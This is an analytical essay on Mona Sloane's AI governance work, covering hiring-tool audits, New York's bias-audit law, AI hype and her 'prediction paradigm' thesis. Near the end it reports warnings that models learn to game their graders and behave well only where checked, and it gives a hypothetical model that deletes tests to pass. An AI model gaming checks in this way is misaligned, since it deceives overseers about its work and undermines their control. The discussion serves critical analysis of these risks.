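The matrix paper describes this trade-off in general terms. Internal auditors can see the data, question the developers and catch a fault before launch, but they work for the company and are unlikely to conclude that its main idea is wrong. External auditors can say so, and the public has more reason to believe them, but they see only what the company lets them see. AI developers have recently tried to combine the two approaches. In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six staff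 of the nonprofit evaluator METR. In "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. Both companies let these evaluators publish their own reports but keep some power to redact them. Sloane does not make this comparison, but her question about who controls the access still applies.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits of small models they had trained themselves. More queries and computing power helped more than access to the model's internals when estimating the gap between two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false answer. That partly supports the auditor Cathy O'Neil, whose mathbabe post *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) defended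 testing from outside, at least where the company is not cheating.

Skill and money are harder to find. Subscriptions to the two personality products cost only $3,004, but the audit also needed seven people with different training and took ten months. An audit using the full matrix would also need historians and fieldwork inside companies. Sloane and her co-authors want the law to require interdisciplinary teams, but they don't say who would pay for them. The historical work may be less of a burden than it looks, because many personality products have the same origins and one good study could cover all of them. Fieldwork has to be repeated for each employer, for the same reason that consultation does.

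In 2025 Sloane's lab released an index of AI used in hiring, as a transparency measure. Applicants and journalists can use such an index to find out what a tool is for without searching through sales pages. It cannot include information that vendors keep private, so it helps most with the top half of the matrix.

There is a reasonable case for doing less. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes audits against fixed criteria, somewhat like audits of a company's books. Two auditors should then reach the same result, a company knows in advance what it must produce, and a buyer can compare products. Questions about the roots of personality testing are harder to audit this way, because historians could disagree about them for years. Lam and colleagues carry out such audits commercially, but their audits also cover governance and risk assessment,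 so they are not narrow in the way Sloane feared. A standard could also include stability or evidence of validity. For example, a regulator could require every vendor of a personality test to publish the test's correlation over 31 days, which anyone could check. The interpretive rows of the matrix would then be more useful to the people who write the standard than to the auditors who apply it.

### New York's bias-audit law

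When the matrix paper appeared, New York City was considering a bill to require yearly "bias audits" of hiring tools. Sloane and her colleagues thought the bill could either bring real accountability or give companies a "bureaucratic shield" for what the researchers called accountability-washing. (The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* uses a similar term.) The bill became Local Law 144 and took effect in July 2023, so there is now some evidence about which of these happened.

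Under the law, an employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring and promotion decisions must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios by race and sex. The employer must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law also leaves open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process. The outreach tool in the invented example could easily go unnoticed.

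Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The law applies if they rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. A firm whose recruiters describe the software's ranking as a suggestion therefore needs no audit, even if another firm using the same software does.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students look for audits as a job applicant would. Among 391 employers, the students found 18 with a published audit report and 13 with a notice to candidates. The researchers did not call the other employers lawbreakers, because an employer with no visible report may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have hidden the report somewhere obscure on its website. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". Employers also have a reason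 not to publish, since the fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio might help someone bring a much larger discrimination case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for more than a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Many lacked demographic data for some applicants, and tools that seemed to meet the common 0.8 benchmark could often have fallen below it if those applicants had been counted. The published ratios are probably also flattering because employers with bad ratios are less likely to publish them. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

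The city did little to correct this. In December 2025 the state comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), written for a firm that sells bias audits, reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the state's auditors found at least 17. The city agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

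Enforcement may now get tougher. The agency has more money, more staff, a research division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. In a November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale tells companies to expect scrutiny of algorithmic decisions and to list their hiring tools. The city has also ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026). Illinois has taken a different approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

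Sloane was right that a vague duty to audit would produce weak audits. Her fear that audits would make bad products respectable has less support. Gerchick and colleagues cite news reports from 2023 that described the law as requiring companies to prove their software was free of bias, and say that employers and vendors gave a similar impression. But nobody has shown that employers bought more pseudoscientific tools as a result, and a company that publishes no audit cannot be using one to improve its reputation. Most employers seem not to have used audits this way. If the city now makes them publish, the concern about pseudoscience will matter more, because a personality test whose scores depend on the file format can still have an impact ratio of 1.0.

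## What does Sloane say about hype, risk and general AI?

Employers buy unreliable personality tests partly because they have heard that AI can read people. In *Tackling AI Hyping* (2024), Sloane, the philosopher David Danks and Emanuel Moss treat this kind of talk as hyping, a practice that many people besides the vendors take part in.

In a hypothetical case, a research team tests a cancer-detection program on 500 scans from one hospital. The university's press officer writes that AI "outperforms doctors", a journalist cuts the sentence about the single hospital, and a hospital manager repeats the claim to the board. Nobody has quite lied, but each gained from the stronger version. Asking the vendor to be honest would fix only part of this problem, because the press officer also needs a reason to keep the caveat.

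Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, analyses the hype around ChatGPT, which includes the pretence that chatbots hold knowledge, a staged battle between technology giants, and talk of either apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling. Warnings of catastrophe can work as publicity, since a product that might end the world sounds powerful, but they can still be true.

People can also discount grand claims about AI too heavily. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Someone who ignored every grand claim about AI would have ignored the claim that it could help settle such problems.

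The essay *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* also argues that correcting false claims is important but often has little to do with the most pressing problems. A hiring tool that does exactly what its vendor promises can still keep the same people out of work. Sloane's book starts from the similar idea that AI systems are not just hype or a deception by technology elites, but also express something wider about how people imagine society.

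### The prediction paradigm

In *A dangerous proposition*, an excerpt from *Predicted*, Sloane compares AI systems to the oracles of ancient Greece. She starts from the claim that AI has become *social infrastructure*, a system built into daily life that shapes how people relate to one another and to institutions. In UVA Data Points' *The Future With AI* (2026), a podcast conversation with her colleague Renée Cummings, she used their call as an example, since one AI system was transcribing the speakers while another steadied the video. People notice such systems, like water pipes, only when something breaks.

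She then claims that all these systems are designed around prediction. A spam filter estimates whether a message is junk, and a chatbot estimates which fragment of a word should come next. Sloane (2026), in *“Predicted” Author Mona Sloane on AI’s Vision for Society*, applies this to everything from old rule-based programs to agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. She accepts prediction as a tool. It helped engineers build aeroplanes, and she credits AI with speeding up drug development. But she worries that schools, health services and employers are starting to put calculated probabilities above other kinds of judgement. She calls this the *prediction paradigm*.

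AI uses data from many people's pasts to predict one person's future. Sloane has hiring in mind, among other institutions, and an invented example shows how a prediction can decide an outcome it was only meant to estimate. Suppose a chain of shops finds that 40 per cent of recruits who had changed jobs twice in three years left within a year, against 20 per cent of everyone else. Its software now rejects any applicant whose risk of leaving is above 30 per cent. If a hundred frequent job-changers apply, the software rejects them all, although about sixty would have stayed. The 40 per cent figure was an estimate for the group, but the cut-off treats every applicant in it as someone who will leave. The chain never learns which sixty would have stayed, because next year's data will cover only the people it hired.

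Perhaps the workers quit because the chain announced its shifts two days ahead and they could not arrange childcare. Managers might have debated the rota, but the software now removes the people most likely to complain about it, so there is less debate. Sloane makes the same argument about whole societies: people silently come to accept a single, fixed future and stop discussing which futures they want. In her September 2026 essay she calls this "the biggest risk of AI".

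The weak point is that the chain could have used the same forecast to change the rota. Rona-Tas (2020), in *Predicting the Future*, complained that algorithms mechanically project the past onto the future, but added that people predict the future to change it. A flood forecast with three scenarios tends to start arguments about where to build. So prediction seems to close off debate mainly when institutions use it to sort people rather than to examine themselves.

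Human judgement isn't automatically more open, either. A manager who distrusted job-changers might have rejected the same hundred people without leaving a 30 per cent threshold for anyone to challenge. Rona-Tas also notes that psychologists have found human judgement worse than algorithms at predicting what individuals will do.

Véliz also makes the comparison with oracles in *Prophecy*, and warns that people who defer to predictions lose control of their lives. Sloane's point about infrastructure is more distinctive, because it explains how debate could stop without anyone deciding to stop it.

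Her account of recruiting suggests that the prediction paradigm has spread unevenly. In the podcast, she explained that recruiters with many identical vacancies have little discretion and use software to shrink the pile of applications. Those looking for scarce specialists, such as nurses or electricians, use it to find candidates and get them to reply, and still rely partly on gut feeling. Recruiters want to keep their authority to judge candidates, and some are going back to personal networks. This is not very reassuring, because entry-level applicants are judged by a forecast while specialists are judged by a person, and someone without useful contacts may be at a disadvantage in both cases.

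Independent reviews of the book seem to be scarce so far. The University of California Press prints four endorsements, all admiring. The most informative is by Lucy Suchman, who studies how people and machines interact. She praises Sloane for explaining how AI treats correlation as a sign of causation. Her wording is clearer than the excerpt's, where Sloane writes that AI hardens a social commitment to causality. The shop chain's software recorded only a correlation, that job-changers leave, and no reason for it.

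The Cavalier Daily's *Mona Sloane joins U.Va. Law for a discussion of her book* (2026) covered a public discussion of the book at Sloane's own university in September. The Digital Technology for Democracy Lab listed Jenny L. Davis, who had edited a journal issue with Sloane, as one of the speakers, so the event was hardly an independent assessment of the book.

### From extraction to prediction

In 2020, Sloane and her co-authors centred their argument about participation on extraction, with companies taking people's work and data and keeping the profit. In the excerpt from *Predicted*, she writes that many critics describe AI chiefly as heightened surveillance and capitalist extraction, a diagnosis she calls "myopic". In her September essay, she still lists surveillance, inequality and the accumulation of wealth as worth investigating, but she thinks the spectacle of so much money distracts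 people from the underlying idea that prediction should organise society.

The newer diagnosis covers cases that the older one fits poorly. For example, a public university that predicts which students will drop out may make no money from it and may sincerely want to help, but it can still start treating an eighteen-year-old as a probable failure.

But when Sloane writes that AI is something "we" do, and that "we" silently agree to a future on a single line, she leaves out people who had no say. In the podcast, the criminologist Cummings spoke instead of high-stakes decisions that people have not all decided to take part in. The rejected job-changers, for example, did not agree to anything. The 2020 paper was better at identifying who gained from an arrangement and who was harmed by it. A theory of prediction needs that too, because the people who can stop using a tool are usually the ones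 who chose to buy it. For data centres, extraction may still be the better word, because a household whose electricity bill goes up has a complaint about who pays, whatever its neighbours believe about the future.

### "Doom or boom"

Sloane's comments on advanced AI are brief and mostly about what people focus on when they discuss it. In May 2026 she told the University of Virginia School of Data Science that she wrote the book because she saw the discussion "wrapped up in doom or boom" and wanted a more sober analysis. In her September essay, she described artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities, as "allegedly inevitable, but always-in-the-future". She was pleased that people's worries had moved from "robot overlords" to the concrete effects of data centres, such as utility bills, noise and falling property values.

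She does take AI agents seriously. She recorded the podcast about a week after the appearance of Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to one another. She said language models were heading towards agents with access to people's messages, email and calendars. She added that, without guardrails, these agents can get into technical infrastructure and change it on their own.

Others think much worse could happen soon. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, November 2026, "'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell..."). Christiano worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. A model that has learned to look good to its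 graders may behave well only where they can check, which is one route to the loss of control that safety researchers fear.

Current capabilities make this harder to dismiss than when Sloane began writing about AI, and "always-in-the-future" is now a poor description of AGI. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In the same month as Sloane's essay, OpenAI shelved a model that had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests (Reuters, September 2026, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports"). None of this establishes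 that a takeover is likely within three years, which is Christiano's judgement.

Sloane's argument about society, infrastructure and time does not depend on AI remaining weak. If anything, better AI makes the problem worse, because an employer has more reason to defer to a forecast that is right 95 per cent of the time than to one that is right 60 per cent of the time. Someone can believe both that prediction is narrowing public debate and that AI may escape human control.

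Sloane's ranking of the risks is harder to defend. She calls the loss of open debate about the future the biggest risk of AI, but an AI takeover would end that debate altogether, so it would be worse by her own standard. She would have to show that a takeover is very unlikely, or that worrying about it does more harm than good, and she does neither in the essay or the excerpt. It is also odd to treat forecasts like Christiano's as closing off the future, since people who give such warnings usually hope to be wrong.

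Sloane could reasonably reply that talk of superintelligence can leave the impression that only a few specialists are qualified to have an opinion. In the podcast, Cummings asked her about the quip that natural stupidity is more frightening than artificial intelligence, and Sloane rejected it as disempowering. She thinks people who aren't experts in AI have a place in decisions about it. That is a good argument for including more people in the discussion of takeover risk, but a much weaker argument for discussing something else instead.

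### Does "prediction" describe an agent?

The claim that prediction is the design principle of *all* AI seems too broad. For example, an old rule-based program can refuse a benefit to anyone earning above a limit without forecasting anything.

Agents are the more important case. Developers first train a language model to predict text, adjusting it to give a high probability to whichever word fragment came next. Later, they often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The model still produces probabilities for the next fragment, but they are no longer simply estimates of what a person would have written.

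Suppose a model has to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. A model that only imitated programmers would write the sort of repair they usually write. A model trained on the score might discover that it can delete the tests. "Predicting" which action will earn a reward is too broad a description to explain much about AI, since a person crossing the road is also a prediction system in that sense. The danger here comes much more from the goal and how the developers scored it than from any assumption that the future will resemble the past.

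Sloane came close to this point herself in the podcast, when she described a social media system that promotes addictive content because its designers told it to maximise clicks. Clicks stand in for what people value, much as a high score stands in for real help in Christiano's warning. She also described AI as a bureaucratic technology that automates decisions and spreads any mistake in them at scale, which fits agents better than describing AI as prediction does. An account built around badly chosen targets might have given her and the safety researchers more to talk about.

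Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", show that it is possible to focus on institutions without dismissing advanced AI. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, and they want institutional reform and a society better able to absorb shocks. Their position is close to Sloane's politics, but it includes a firmer claim about timing, which events could prove wrong.

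They also see a growing gap between how well AI performs on tasks whose results can be checked and on open-ended ones. That may matter for her thesis because nobody can easily check whether a school admitted the right students, the way a computer can check a mathematical proof. The institutions she worries about could therefore go on trusting poor predictions for a long time.

### Who gets to deliberate?

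Sloane's main remedy is collective deliberation, which she makes concrete by describing her own classroom. She asked what a university is for, decided that students should learn how to learn, and made the room nearly free of technology. Phones stay in bags, and laptops come out only for research tasks. Students may use AI for initial research and brainstorming on a paper if they record the date, the tool, the model and the prompt. She reports that students are more focused and happy with the arrangement. This is a teacher's impression with no comparison group, but the example does show someone deciding on a purpose before choosing a tool.

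Sloane is working with a vice provost to set up a student technology council. Students would elect its members, who would advise the administration and faculty on innovation, data governance and buying digital systems. She reasons that students leave behind data that could be used to make predictions about them for years. LSE's *How AI is influencing society with Dr Mona Sloane* lists a 2025 piece she co-wrote on the idea, "Students in the Driver's Seat".

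The title suggests more than an advisory council can deliver. Administrators still make the decisions, so the students are only being consulted, and Sloane spent years warning how consultation can go wrong. Elections help, because members would answer to other students rather than to whoever invited them. It would help more if the university had to give written reasons for rejecting the council's advice, or if the council could delay a purchase.

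Such a council could probably do the most in procurement, because a public body has more leverage over a vendor before it signs a contract than after. It could, for example, refuse to buy a personality test until the vendor shows that a CV's file format does not change the score. A large university system or a city might be able to impose terms that no single applicant could.

Sloane also co-chaired, with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, the workshops recorded in the National Academies' proceedings *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). The workshops, held in June and July 2024, were meant to add to the voluntary risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. In UVA School of Data Science's *Charting a safer path for AI*, Sloane said that following such guidelines is in organisations' own interest even without federal regulation, because it helps them anticipate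 real risks. She also hoped the proceedings would help more people take part in decisions about procurement and governance. The proceedings record the views of individual speakers, which the planning committee did not endorse.

Some of the best material in the National Academies' *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), the record of the final session, is about how to hear from people who do not use AI terminology. Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau described searching a database of complaints for problems with bank chatbots. Searching for "human" turned up useful cases, because many customers complained that they could not reach one and never mentioned a chatbot. Another speaker, Jill Crisman, was helping to build a public database of AI's impacts, similar to the database of failures that Sloane and her co-authors had proposed in 2020. Sloane asked what its builders had learned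 from opening it to the public. Crisman answered that it helped researchers agree on how to describe harms, which they need to do before they can count them.

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy proposed prohibiting any system that people cannot control after its release. Ravi Parikh, a member of the planning committee, answered that autonomous systems can bring significant benefits if experts help design them for a particular purpose. TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* reported doubts at the workshops that human overseers would be enough. Madeleine Clare Elish of Google wanted more research on which people are involved in an AI system and which decisions they actually make.
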